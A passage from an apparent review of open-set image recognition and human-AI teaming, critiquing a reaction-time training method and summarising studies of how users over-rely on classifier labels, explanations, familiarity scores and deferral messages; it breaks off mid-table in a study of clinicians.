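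This analogy has some independent support. *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues, 2020) compared people with MSD-Net on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. When the noise was adjusted so that both had similar accuracy, people and the network gained accuracy from extra time in a very similar way. This result describes averages, and the match for individual pictures may be much looser. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, which used a different network, the correlation between the network's time and people's time was only 0.15 among the 60% of pictures that people answered fastest.

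Huang and colleagues turned human reaction times into training targets by dividing them into five bins with roughly equal numbers of measurements. The target is the first exit for pictures in the fastest bin and the fifth exit for those in the slowest. For example, a picture with an average time of 5.5 seconds has a target of exit 2.

The training loss for a picture $x$ has three parts, all with a weight of one in the experiments:

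$$L(x) = L_C(x) + \frac{R_{\max} - R_x}{R_{\max}} + \big|E_{\text{target}}(x) - E(x)\big|$$

$L_C$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The middle term, called the performance loss, depends on the picture's average human time $R_x$ and the maximum time $R_{\max}$ (28 seconds). The last term, the exit loss, is the distance between the target exit and the exit $E(x)$ the picture took. During training, a picture leaves at an exit only if its top score is above that exit's threshold and its label is correct.

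Suppose a picture with an average time of 5.5 seconds has a cross-entropy loss of 1.2 and leaves at exit 4 instead of exit 2. The performance loss is 22.5/28, or about 0.8, and the exit loss is 2, so the three losses add up to 4.0.

With the formula as printed, ordinary gradient training should teach the network only what it would learn from cross-entropy alone. Training changes each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and the two extra terms provide no such direction. The performance loss contains only human times, so it stays at 0.8 whatever the network does. The exit loss stays at 2 until the picture moves to a different exit, which a tiny change in a weight almost never causes.

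Huang and colleagues write that the performance loss gives more weight to pictures that people recognise quickly. That would be true if they multiplied the cross-entropy loss by it, but their formula adds the two, so the software may not follow the formula. Their journal version (2023) links to the code, which is a better starting point than the equation for anyone who wants to reuse the method.

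### The reported gains

The test set had 336,453 new pictures of known classes and 48,067 pictures of unknown ones, far more than the 33,548 pictures in the training set. In the journal version, the full loss raised the detection rate for unknown classes from 21.05% to 54.23%. The share of pictures of known classes that the network named correctly rose from 26.67% to 36.48%. These percentages are averages over five training runs.

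The gain in naming is less certain than it looks, because the 26.67% has a standard error of 7.76 points. With five runs, this means that the results of ordinary training varied enormously. Three runs at 39% and two at 8%, for instance, would give about the same average and spread, and then the successful runs would have done as well as the new method. (A preprint gave 30.20% and 39.67% for the same comparison, while its abstract claimed a gain of 18%. The journal abstract corrected this to 9.81%.)

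There is better evidence that the training changed in some way. In the preprint, accuracy on validation pictures rose from 54.0% to 60.0%, with standard errors of only 0.3 points. Adding the performance loss without the exit loss made little difference to any of the results. The detection rate, for example, was 23.95%, with a standard error of almost three points. This fits the argument that a constant term has no effect, but it does not explain the effect of the exit loss.

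The detection rate is also hard to interpret because of the network's rejection rule. The threshold at each exit is the median top score on validation pictures, and the network rejects a picture whose top score is below the threshold at all five exits. Among pictures that score like the validation ones, the network would reject about 3% ($0.5^5$) if the scores at the five exits were unrelated, and 50% if each picture ranked the same at every exit. A new loss could therefore raise the detection rate from 21% to around 50% just by making the exits agree more, without making the network any better at telling unknown classes from known ones. The false alarm rate would then rise as well.

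According to the preprint's counts, the network with the full loss wrongly rejected only 868 known pictures, a false alarm rate of 0.26%. If that rate is right, the improvement is real and very large, but the rate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the method. About 60% of known pictures never got a correct label at any exit, so under the paper's rule they went on to the last one. For the false alarm rate to be so low, nearly all of these mislabelled pictures must have scored above a threshold that half of the validation pictures fall below. Mislabelled pictures usually score lower than correctly labelled ones, so the counts or the description of the rule may be wrong.

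Another flaw in the rule for known pictures is that it relies on the correct answers. A known test picture leaves at an exit only if its label there is correct, so a picture that gets a confident wrong label at the first exit can continue and get a correct one at the third. In actual use, the system would have returned the wrong label. The naming figures are therefore too high for all versions of MSD-Net. The comparison between losses may still be valid, but MSD-Net has an unfair advantage over other methods.

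### The rival methods

The abstract reports that the new method beat ten others on multiple metrics. Two of the ten are versions of MSD-Net trained with the simpler losses. The table shows the preprint's results for all of them.

| Method | Unknown pictures rejected | Known pictures named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| SVM with a threshold | 55.04% | 0.60% |
| P<sub>I</sub>-SVM | 8.31% | 0.28% |
| W-SVM | 9.21% | 0.09% |
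| EVM | 99.39% | 0.45% |
| OpenMax | 32.41% | 0.39% |
| OSRCI | 1.11% | 0.36% |
| CROSR | 85.78% | 1.92% |
| CAC-OSR | 94.55% | 0.05% |
| MSD-Net, cross-entropy | 21.05% | 30.20% |
| MSD-Net, with performance loss | 23.95% | 31.97% |
| MSD-Net, full loss | 54.23% | 39.67% |

Seven of the eight outside methods classified fewer than 1% of the known pictures correctly, while random guessing among the 293 classes would be right 0.34% of the time. Some scored this low partly because they rejected almost everything. EVM, for example, accepted only 0.6% of the known pictures. But OSRCI accepted almost 99% of them and still did no better than guessing.

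Huang and colleagues were surprised by these results and attributed them mainly to the small training set. They also had to shrink the pictures for some methods and compress the features for others. All of this could lower accuracy, but MSD-Net trained with ordinary cross-entropy on the same small set, without human reaction times, classified about 30% of the pictures from known classes correctly. The four methods at the top of the table also used features from MSD-Net, and compression would have to destroy nearly all the useful information in those features to bring accuracy down to 0.6%.

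Poor tuning is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. Huang and colleagues chose not to tune the rival methods because they had done little tuning of their own method. But settings that suit a dataset with ten classes can fail completely on one with 293. OpenMax had worked much better in other ImageNet tests, although the networks in those tests had far more training pictures.

Two of the results look like programming errors. P<sub>I</sub>-SVM rejected 99.7% of the known pictures and accepted 99.6% of the unknown ones, and W-SVM was reversed in almost the same way. A method that gets nearly every picture wrong still separates the two groups almost perfectly, whereas one that could not detect unknown classes would treat them alike. Swapping the first method's two answers would make it the best detector in the table. The preprint also reports a detection rate of 9.21% for W-SVM, although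 by its counts the method rejected no unknown pictures.

The results for the rival methods are therefore not evidence that training on human reaction times works better than other open-set methods. A more useful baseline would have been a well-trained ordinary classifier that rejects a picture when its highest logit is low. Vaze and colleagues showed that such a classifier can match methods with special training on the usual open-set benchmarks.

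### Human information or an extra loss term?

Comparing MSD-Net with and without the new loss does not show that human reaction times caused the improvement, because the full loss both adds human information and influences which exit each picture takes from the network. Spreading pictures over the five exits might help even if the targets were not based on human data.

Shuffling the reaction times, so that each picture gets the time of another picture, would test whether the model needs the human data. The loss would keep the same form and the same mixture of target exits but would no longer include information about which pictures people find hard. If the detection rate stayed near 54%, the human data would be unnecessary. A developer could also set the targets from another network's confidence, which costs far less than collecting 200,000 human answers. The paper reports neither test.

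Reporting results for the 40 timed classes separately from the other 253 would also help. If the network learns something about particular pictures from the human times, the timed classes should benefit most.

Dulay, Poltoratski and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Guiding Machine Perception with Psychophysics* that a loss that does the opposite of what people do, by giving more weight to the pictures people find hard, might also improve a model. If so, an improvement would not mean that the model had become more like a person.

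### Later work with human data

The evidence that reaction times help with known classes is modest but somewhat more consistent. *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Handwritten Document Transcription* (2019), which introduced the performance loss, found lower average error rates in almost every comparison when it used human readers' reaction times.

Dulay and colleagues asked people whether two handwritten characters were the same, with 1,000 participants in each of four experiments. They multiplied the cross-entropy loss for wrongly labelled characters by a penalty that was larger when people had answered quickly. Unlike adding a constant to the loss, this changes what the network learns. The network's accuracy rose by 1.1% on average. Penalties based on reaction times generally helped, but penalties based on people's accuracy did not always help.

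The group has since reused the ImageNet reaction times in *Using Human Perception to Regularize Transfer Learning* (Cruz, Dulay and Scheirer, 2025), which compared a term based on these times with ordinary regularisers, general-purpose ways to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. A network called PredNet scored 0.64 (± 0.04) with the human term, 0.62 (± 0.02) with a standard penalty on large weights, and 0.59 (± 0.03) with no regulariser. These differences are too small to show whether the human information had an effect beyond ordinary regularisation. It is also unclear whether the human term improved the score, because the table's caption says that lower is better while the text describes the human term as an improvement.

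When Cruz and colleagues moved the human data between tasks, such as from recognising objects to reading handwriting, the results changed by −3.1% to +1.9%. They left unknown classes for later studies, so they did not repeat the open-set result, and there seems to be no independent replication of it.

Other human data may be more useful than a single reaction time per picture. In *MENTOR*, Crum and Czajka (2025) pre-trained networks on saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that people consider important. They report that this detected unknown kinds of fake iris scans, computer-generated faces and abnormal chest X-rays better than ImageNet pre-training or earlier human-guided methods. These tasks only require telling normal pictures from abnormal ones, so the results don't show whether a network with hundreds of known classes would also benefit.

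A long reaction time shows that someone found a picture difficult, but not why. The animal may have been partly hidden, the photograph may have been blurred, or the person may have been unsure whether it was a fox. A saliency map can at least show the network which part of a picture is relevant.

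## What users do when the classifier shows a confident label

In most real systems, the user sees the classifier's label next to the picture, and often a confidence value or an explanation too. Tests of people on their own leave this out. The label could make an unknown class easier to catch, because a user can check the label "dog" against a picture of a fox. It could also make the class harder to catch if users trust the model more than what they see. Researchers define reliance as how far a user's decision follows the model's output, and over-reliance as following that output when it is wrong.

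Few studies of how users rely on a classifier's labels include unknown classes. Most use pictures from known classes that the model has mislabelled. But a user deciding whether a fish is an electric ray faces the same question whether or not the fish's true class is on the model's list. These studies are useful evidence about unknown classes, as long as their wrong labels are about as convincing as the ones an unknown class would get.

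### Agreement inside and outside the training data

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested whether people follow a model less when an input differs from the model's training data. They used tables and text, not images. In two tasks, participants read a defendant's age, sex, race and criminal record. In one, they predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in the other, whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. In a third task, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

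Liu and colleagues trained linear models on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, or on biographies of at least 281 characters, and then also tested them on younger defendants and shorter biographies. The possible answers stayed the same, and none of the inputs came from an unknown class.

Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups. Everyone judged ten inputs from inside the model's training range and ten from outside it. One group worked alone. The other five first studied examples with explanations, and three of these also saw the model's prediction for each input they judged. The table gives the accuracy of the people who worked alone and of the model:

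| Task | People, inside | Model, inside | People, outside | Model, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Inside the training range, every group did worse than the model. Outside that range, the groups roughly matched the model on the two defendant tasks and did worse on the profession task. No group did significantly better than the model on any task, inside or outside the range.

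In the defendant tasks, participants agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often outside its training range. Agreement also fell in the group that worked without seeing the model's predictions, so at least part of the drop must have occurred because people's own judgments of young defendants differed from those predictions. The drop alone therefore does not show that participants noticed the model was outside its range. For biographies, agreement was slightly higher outside the range, perhaps because a short text gave people less reason to overrule the model.

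On inputs outside the training range, participants were more likely to give the same wrong answer as the model when they could see its prediction. Across the three tasks, this held in nearly every comparison between groups. Interactive explanations, which let participants change an input and see how the prediction changed, did not reduce this tendency, but participants in the defendant tasks found them more useful than fixed explanations.

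These tasks are a poor guide to how people would treat a picture of a fox. Participants who worked alone on the defendant tasks did only slightly better than chance, so they had little knowledge of their own for judging the model's answer, whereas most people can recognise a fox.

### Accepting right labels and rejecting wrong ones

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) ran a similar test with images in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. Participants first saw a few examples of the class that the classifier had chosen. They then saw the picture with the classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. About 360 people judged ImageNet pictures and 355 judged pictures of 200 bird species. Each person judged 30 pictures. Half of the labels were wrong, but every picture came from a known class. A typical mistake was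 a Forster's tern labelled "common tern".

One group saw only the label and confidence of an ordinary ResNet-50. Another also saw up to five nearest neighbours, the most similar training pictures from the predicted class. Two further groups saw training pictures with boxes around matching regions, such as the bird's head in the input picture and in a training picture. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr are two methods for finding these regions.

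| What users saw | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Birds: right labels accepted | Birds: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 92% | 71% | 90% | 41% |
| Nearest neighbours | 95% | 56% | 96% | 33% |
| Matching regions (EMD-Corr) | 94% | 64% | 85% | 50% |
| Matching regions (CHM-Corr) | 95% | 60% | 86% | 53% |

(The ImageNet figures follow from the published accuracies and acceptance rates, given that half of the labels were wrong.)

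Without an explanation, users accepted 29% of the wrong labels on ImageNet, where most classes are familiar, and 59% of the wrong labels on birds. They had time to look and example pictures of the named class, and their only task was checking labels. Half the labels they saw were wrong, a far higher share than most users would see.

Showing users nearest neighbours was associated with more acceptance of both right and wrong labels. This makes sense because the method picks the training pictures of the predicted class that most resemble the new picture, so even a wrong label comes with pictures that seem to support it. A fox labelled "dog" would presumably appear next to the most fox-like dogs in the training data. In the ImageNet test, for example, the classifiers labelled a tow truck "cab". All six users who saw no explanatory pictures rejected the label, but three of the six who saw similar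 training pictures accepted it.

Matching regions did help with birds. Users rejected more of both the wrong and the right labels, but their overall accuracy rose from 65.5% to 67.6% with EMD-Corr and 69.7% with CHM-Corr. When Giang Nguyen and colleagues showed the training pictures from these two methods without the boxes, users rejected only 35% and 39% of the wrong labels, so the boxes themselves seem to have mattered. Some boxes fell on the background, which may have made users doubt the classifier and reject more labels.

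On ImageNet, the group without explanations was the most accurate, at 81.6%. This comparison is confounded because each group judged the output of a different classifier and so saw different pictures and mistakes. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, all participants judged a single classifier, and nearest neighbours helped.

In another division of labour, the classifier labels images alone when its confidence is high, and users check the rest. With ResNet-50, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 86.1% to 88.6%, but on birds by less than 0.1 percentage points. Under this rule, users can't catch confident errors on unknown classes. For example, if the classifier was not trained on foxes and labels one "dog" with 95% confidence, no user sees the picture.

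### When users do not know the classes

Users may have missed more wrong labels on birds because they knew less about birds, but the two tests also differed in other ways. Ford and Keane (2022) made a closer comparison in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*. They asked 96 English speakers from the USA, the UK and Ireland to judge a network's labels for handwritten digits. Half the digits were ordinary Arabic numerals and half were in Kannada, the script of an Indian language. The researchers matched the two sets for how much the pictures varied.

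All the digits belonged to known classes. For each script, participants judged 12 correct labels and 9 incorrect ones, each shown with the three nearest training examples. Before starting on a script, they saw an average image of each digit.

| | Arabic numerals | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels recognised as right | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
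| Average time on a wrong label | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

Participants rated each label on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". The figures for right labels exclude midpoint ratings, and those for wrong labels probably do too. If so, people caught fewer than 43% of all the wrong Kannada labels. The average rating for these labels was 3.15, slightly toward agreement.

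Lack of knowledge thus hurt people's performance only slightly when the label was right but badly when it was wrong. They spent no longer on the wrong Kannada labels than on the wrong Arabic ones, and they still rated the explanations for those Kannada labels 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness on average. A user's opinion of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it helps them catch mistakes.

Ford and Keane conclude that the examples helped people judge right labels in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment cannot show this because every participant saw explanations. They describe an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues that used ordinary numerals and included people who saw no explanations. In that experiment, the examples made people rate wrong labels as less wrong, although people still recognised those labels as mistakes.

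A user who sees an input's three nearest neighbours in the training set can tell that some examples look similar, but not how much a class can vary or where the next class begins. Someone who knows the numeral 2 can accept one with a loop at the bottom and still tell it from an 8. A person unfamiliar with numerals would struggle to tell a badly written digit from a different one. A layperson using a skin-lesion app probably has a similar difficulty, because they know less about how lesions vary than about how foxes do.

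### Dog breeds missing from the list

In one study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) showed people a classifier's labels for unknown classes. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The network was trained to recognize ten dog breeds, including beagles, pugs and Saint Bernards. Each screen showed pictures of four breeds with the network's labels and attribution maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each label. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

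In one condition, the dogs belonged to breeds that were not among the ten. Participants did not recommend the model, and the main reason they gave was its wrong labels. This is mildly encouraging, but participants judged the model as a whole after seeing several mislabelled dogs together, which is much easier than catching a single unknown dog in ordinary use. The experiment does not give a rejection rate for individual pictures or show whether anyone realised that the breeds were missing from the list.

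The attribution maps seem to have contributed little. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same pattern with two other kinds of faulty model, one trained on mislabelled pictures and one that had lost the weights of its top layer. In both cases, participants rejected the model mostly because of the labels it gave.

A third faulty model gave a better test of the maps because it had learned to recognise each breed by the picture's background. Most participants said the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Yet the median ratings for the three types of map were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 1, 2 and 1 for the model trained on mislabelled pictures. Some participants still recommended the model that relied on backgrounds.

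Heat maps can also look sensible when the input is from an unknown class. In a separate test without participants, the researchers compared heat maps of clothing pictures from a network trained on clothing with those from networks trained on other things. Some of the maps looked alike, especially those from an ImageNet network, even though their pixel rankings were nearly unrelated for most methods. A heat map that neatly covers the object therefore doesn't show that the network was trained on the object's class.

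Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the labels because they already knew something about dogs. The Kannada results suggest that users without such knowledge could have little basis for rejecting a wrong label when the map looks reasonable.

### Can people foresee the label?

A user who could predict how a network mislabels strange inputs would know which labels to double-check. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone argue that people are surprisingly good at this. They mainly used 48 of the unrecognisable fooling images that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same answers and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

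Much of the disagreement comes from scoring. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated how often the average participant matched it:

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
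| One of 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| One of eight static-like pictures for a given label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a participant who guesses will match the network once on average. Anyone with two or more matches therefore counted as agreeing with it, even if they disagreed on the other 46 pictures. Half of the participants with exactly one match counted as well. For people who answer at random, the chances of no match and of one match are

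$$P(0) = \left(\tfrac{47}{48}\right)^{48} \approx 36.4\%, \qquad P(1) = 48 \cdot \tfrac{1}{48}\left(\tfrac{47}{48}\right)^{47} \approx 37.2\%$$

This leaves 26.4% with two or more matches. Adding half of the 37.2% gives 45%, so under this method 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network.

Both sets of figures are correct. Counting participants is a reasonable way to test whether there is any agreement at all, as Dujmović and colleagues accept, and 10.1% is nearly five times chance. But it means the average participant matched fewer than five of the 48 labels, and none of the 335 participants in the two versions of this task matched half of them. The average is more useful to someone designing a system, because it indicates how often a user would foresee a particular mistake.

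Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments to find out where the agreement came from. In one, participants chose among four labels for each of ten fooling images. They picked the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, when the other three named things that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

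This test was harsh because the researchers picked the alternatives by eye to be tempting. Still, the network chose "volcano" with over 99% confidence from a thousand classes that included all these alternatives. The result suggests that participants mostly used colour or shape to rule out labels that clearly didn't fit.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which images they saw. Using the same ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues compared the fooling images that people had rated most and least like the named object. Agreement was well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. They also generated new static-like images, for which agreement was no better than chance.

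An earlier paper by the same team, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), reports that people's confidence in their choices was much lower than the network's 99.6%. A person who picks the network's label may therefore still regard it as a guess.

People also seem not to have used any special insight into the network. When Zhou and Firestone asked a new group "What is this?" instead of asking them to think like a machine, average agreement with the network was 10.0%, about the same as before.

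Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. Neither the network nor the participants could make that distinction in their answers. This is a reason for a user interface to ask "Is this a bagel?", which allows the user to say no, instead of "Which of these labels fits best?". Neither team tested ordinary photographs of unknown classes, where the user may know exactly what the object is.

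### Measuring over-reliance

Estimates of over-reliance depend on which answers the researchers count as wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (November 2026) tested 51 people who judged medical images with a classifier's help. The over-reliance rate was 15.6% by the dataset's original labels. A panel of radiologists then reviewed the 50 images and found 23 ambiguous. Leaving these out lowered the rate to 11.4%, and correcting the labels of the remaining 27 lowered it to 7.8%.

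Half of the apparent over-reliance came from unclear images and faulty labels, not from people following a classifier that was clearly wrong. All the images fell within the classifier's task, but mislabelled pictures such as the CIFAR-10 fox labelled "cat" would distort a test with unknown classes in the same way. The 7.8% covers only misses, because the classifier made no false positive errors on the 27 clear images.

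Recent studies can also exclude unknown classes by limiting the answers participants can give. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants see a classifier's label for a bird and must choose between Le Conte's sparrow and Savannah sparrow. This design suits a study of how people use advice on a hard distinction, but participants can't answer that the bird is a third species.

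Users may also need to know which classes the classifier can choose from. In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), participants judged whether a model's labels were right, and one complained that this was hard without knowing which classes the model had learned. The researchers agreed that a list of classes would help but worried that it would bias people towards accepting the classes on it and rejecting others. A bias against objects missing from the list is useful for catching unknown classes.

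## Warning users that an input may be from an unknown class

In most of these studies, users saw a label and nothing to suggest that the picture might lie outside the classifier's classes. A system with a detector can tell them. Suppose a classifier labels a fox "dog" and the detector scores the picture as unfamiliar. The user could then see:

- no label, only a message that the system could not classify the picture
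- the label "dog" with a warning next to it
- the label with a score for how familiar the picture is, such as 35 out of 100
- the label with the most similar pictures from the training data

Hiding the label stops users from following it, but it also hides correct labels whenever the alarm is false. The other displays leave the decision to users, who may ignore or misread them.

### Faces in a skin classifier

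Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested the detectors and the people who would see their output. They began with a network that sorts close-up pictures of skin into seven conditions, including melanoma, ordinary moles and vascular lesions (marks formed by blood vessels). It was right on 92% of test pictures from its own dataset. When they gave it portraits of 102 adults, it labelled every face a vascular lesion. Someone using a phone app could easily cause this mistake by photographing their whole face instead of one mark on it. The network also assigned skin conditions to CIFAR-10 pictures of things like ships and frogs.

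They then tried three rejection scores: the Mahalanobis score, the energy score and a score based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly features occur together. The Gram score checks whether these values fall within the range for training pictures of the predicted class. The table shows the share of pictures that each score rejected when it kept 95% of those from known classes.

| Pictures | Mahalanobis | Gram matrices | Energy |
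|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 95.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 5.1% |
| Another skin dataset (ISIC 2017) | 10.1% | 25.9% | 14.3% |

The energy score rejected no faces even though its AUROC for them was 80.5%. This can happen if the faces score as less familiar than most skin pictures but more familiar than the least familiar 5% of them. A stricter threshold would have rejected many faces, but also far more skin pictures. On networks for lung sounds and body movements, the first two scores again rejected at least 96% of unrelated recordings, while the energy score rejected at most 8%.

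The 10% for the other skin dataset is less serious than it looks, because those pictures mostly show conditions the network already knows, from a different collection. The network was right on 74% of them, so a detector that rejected them all would have discarded nearly three correct answers for every wrong one. The experiment included no near unknowns, such as eczema. The algorithms in the skin-lesion competition almost never recognised such conditions, so the 100% for faces is weak evidence of how the detector would handle them.

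### Showing a familiarity score

Park and colleagues turned the detector's output into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100. If $s$ is a picture's acceptance score, $s_t$ the threshold that keeps 95% of known pictures and $s_{\max}$ the highest value, an accepted picture gets

$$90 + 10 \cdot \frac{s - s_t}{s_{\max} - s_t}$$

A rejected picture scores below 90, and the score falls to 0 as the picture becomes less familiar. Nearly all suitable pictures therefore score at least 90, so a low score stands out. The score also lets users distinguish a borderline picture from a very unfamiliar one, which a simple warning does not.

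The same rule gives at least 90 to every unknown picture that the detector misses. With the Mahalanobis score, about 90% of the pictures in the other skin dataset would have scored 90 or more, although the network got about a quarter of that dataset wrong. The name "confidence score" may also mislead users into reading 95 as a 95% chance that the diagnosis is right, when the score only measures how much the picture resembles the training data.

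In the user study, 192 people on Mechanical Turk each saw 24 simulated results from the three health models. Half of the results included a confidence score. The inputs were pictures, sounds or movement data, some suitable and some unsuitable, and the diagnoses were positive or negative. Participants rated how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

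The score had a medium effect on trust (r = 0.39) and a small one on decisions (r = 0.18), where r measures how consistently people's answers changed when the score appeared and 0 means no consistent change. Both effects were largest for pictures (0.44 and 0.23) and smallest for movement data (0.36 and 0.13). The movement data was shown as a graph that few participants could have interpreted themselves.

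Park and colleagues conclude that high scores raised trust and low scores reduced it, as a good warning should, but their results don't clearly support this. The effect on trust was 0.475 for high scores and 0.317 for low ones. The combined effect was 0.39, almost exactly the average of the two, as one would expect if trust had risen in both cases. If the effects had gone in opposite directions, they would largely have cancelled out. The researchers may have counted a fall in trust after a low score as a positive effect, but they don't say so, and they give no average ratings that would show whether trust rose or fell.

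Users need to trust suitable inputs more and unsuitable ones less, so higher average trust would not be a success in itself. A display that makes every result look more scientific could raise the average while making people worse at telling the two kinds of input apart. The study also does not measure whether users made correct decisions. All the cases were hypothetical, so nobody faced the consequences of trusting a bad diagnosis.

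The researchers also didn't randomise the scores. Suitable inputs always had high scores and unsuitable ones low scores, so the scores matched what an attentive participant could already see. The study therefore can't show what happens when a face gets a score of 95. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) includes a control with random scores. In that experiment, people judged whether a model had answered questions about pictures correctly, and some saw scores for the quality of the model's explanations. On one dataset, the best version of the score raised accuracy by 11.1% and reduced over-reliance by 15.4%, and the real scores worked better than random ones. Those scores rate explanations rather than familiarity, but the result makes it more plausible that users can benefit from an informative score.

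Park and colleagues also tested whether people had learned which inputs the models could handle. After each type of data, participants looked at five examples and picked those that should get a high score. The researchers compared these picks with the right ones using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items in both sets by the number in either. If examples 1, 2 and 3 are right and someone picks 2, 3 and 4, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. The average index was 0.75 for pictures, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement data.

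This result is weaker than it sounds if three of the five examples were right, because a person who picked all five would then get 0.6. There was also no group that chose examples without seeing any scores, and many people would know without training that a skin classifier needs a picture of a skin mark.

The format of the number may matter more than its precision. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that showing people calibrated uncertainty instead of a model's raw confidence did not significantly improve how they relied on the model, but it suggests that frequencies may help. A familiarity score is easy to express as a frequency, such as "only 1 in 100 pictures of the known classes looks this unusual". This wording also makes it harder to mistake the score for the chance that the label is right.

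### Withholding the label or adding a warning

In selective prediction, a system gives an answer for some inputs and leaves the rest to a person. Many simulations of such systems assume that the person will then decide as they would have alone. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using wildlife pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The 198 participants judged whether each picture contained an animal, which might be just a speck on the horizon.

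Everyone judged 80 pictures on which the model was too uncertain to decide. The researchers chose them so that its preferred answer was right for half. For each picture, participants saw the model's answer, a message that the model had deferred, both, or neither. They had the following accuracy:

| | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |
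| Not told | 58.4% | about 56% |

(The figures on the right follow from the published averages.)

People were most accurate when they were told that the model had deferred but could not see its answer. Averaged over both rows, accuracy was 60.2% with the answer hidden and 57.8% with it shown. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult picture, but they did not measure how long people looked.

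When the model's answer was wrong and people saw it without a warning, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, which is below chance. In the other three conditions, accuracy averaged 50.6% and was close to chance in each. Adding a warning therefore seems to have removed most of the harm from showing a wrong answer. This is the best evidence here for showing a label with a warning, although hiding the label still worked better overall.

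Whether to hide the label also depends on how often it is right. Compared with seeing neither message, seeing the answer alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If the model is right on a share $p$ of the pictures, the answer helps when

$$5.1\,p > 8.7\,(1 - p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above 63%. For pictures from unknown classes $p$ is zero, so the label can only do harm. But a detector also flags known pictures by mistake. When unknowns are rare, four out of five flagged pictures may be known ones, and if the classifier labels 80% of those correctly, 64% of all the flagged labels are right. Hiding them would then gain nothing. The 63% comes from one difficult yes-or-no task, so other tasks will have a different break-even point.

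An experiment with more classes found a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked about 600 people to name ImageNet pictures, some of them heavily blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost. One group worked without a model, and another saw a model's top label. On two sets of hard distorted pictures, where the top label was almost always wrong, people who saw it were right 16.9% and 40.9% of the time, compared with 23.6% and 52.2% for those who saw no label. Over the whole test, however, the top label raised accuracy from 41% to 63%. A system should therefore withhold labels selectively, which requires a good detector.

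A third group in that experiment saw a prediction set, a list of labels that grows when the model is uncertain. On the hard distorted pictures, these people were right 45.1% and 51.1% of the time, better than with the top label alone. The lists contained the right label for 90% of those pictures. If a classifier has no fox class, its list for a picture of a fox cannot contain the right label, however long it is. An unusually long list might still warn the user, but it also gives them more wrong labels to choose from.

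Not every study finds that the message matters. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, describes work by Hemmer and colleagues in which handing some cases to people improved performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew that a system had chosen those cases.

### When users read meaning into a missing label

When a model withholds an answer, it can change the kind of mistake people make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with sudden breathing failure, described in short case reports with chest X-rays. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, or none of these. Each condition had its own treatment.

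The clinicians first judged three cases alone. For the next six, one group saw all of a model's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and, to imitate an imperfect detector, a few correct ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the second group saw this message, or would have seen it.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
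|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
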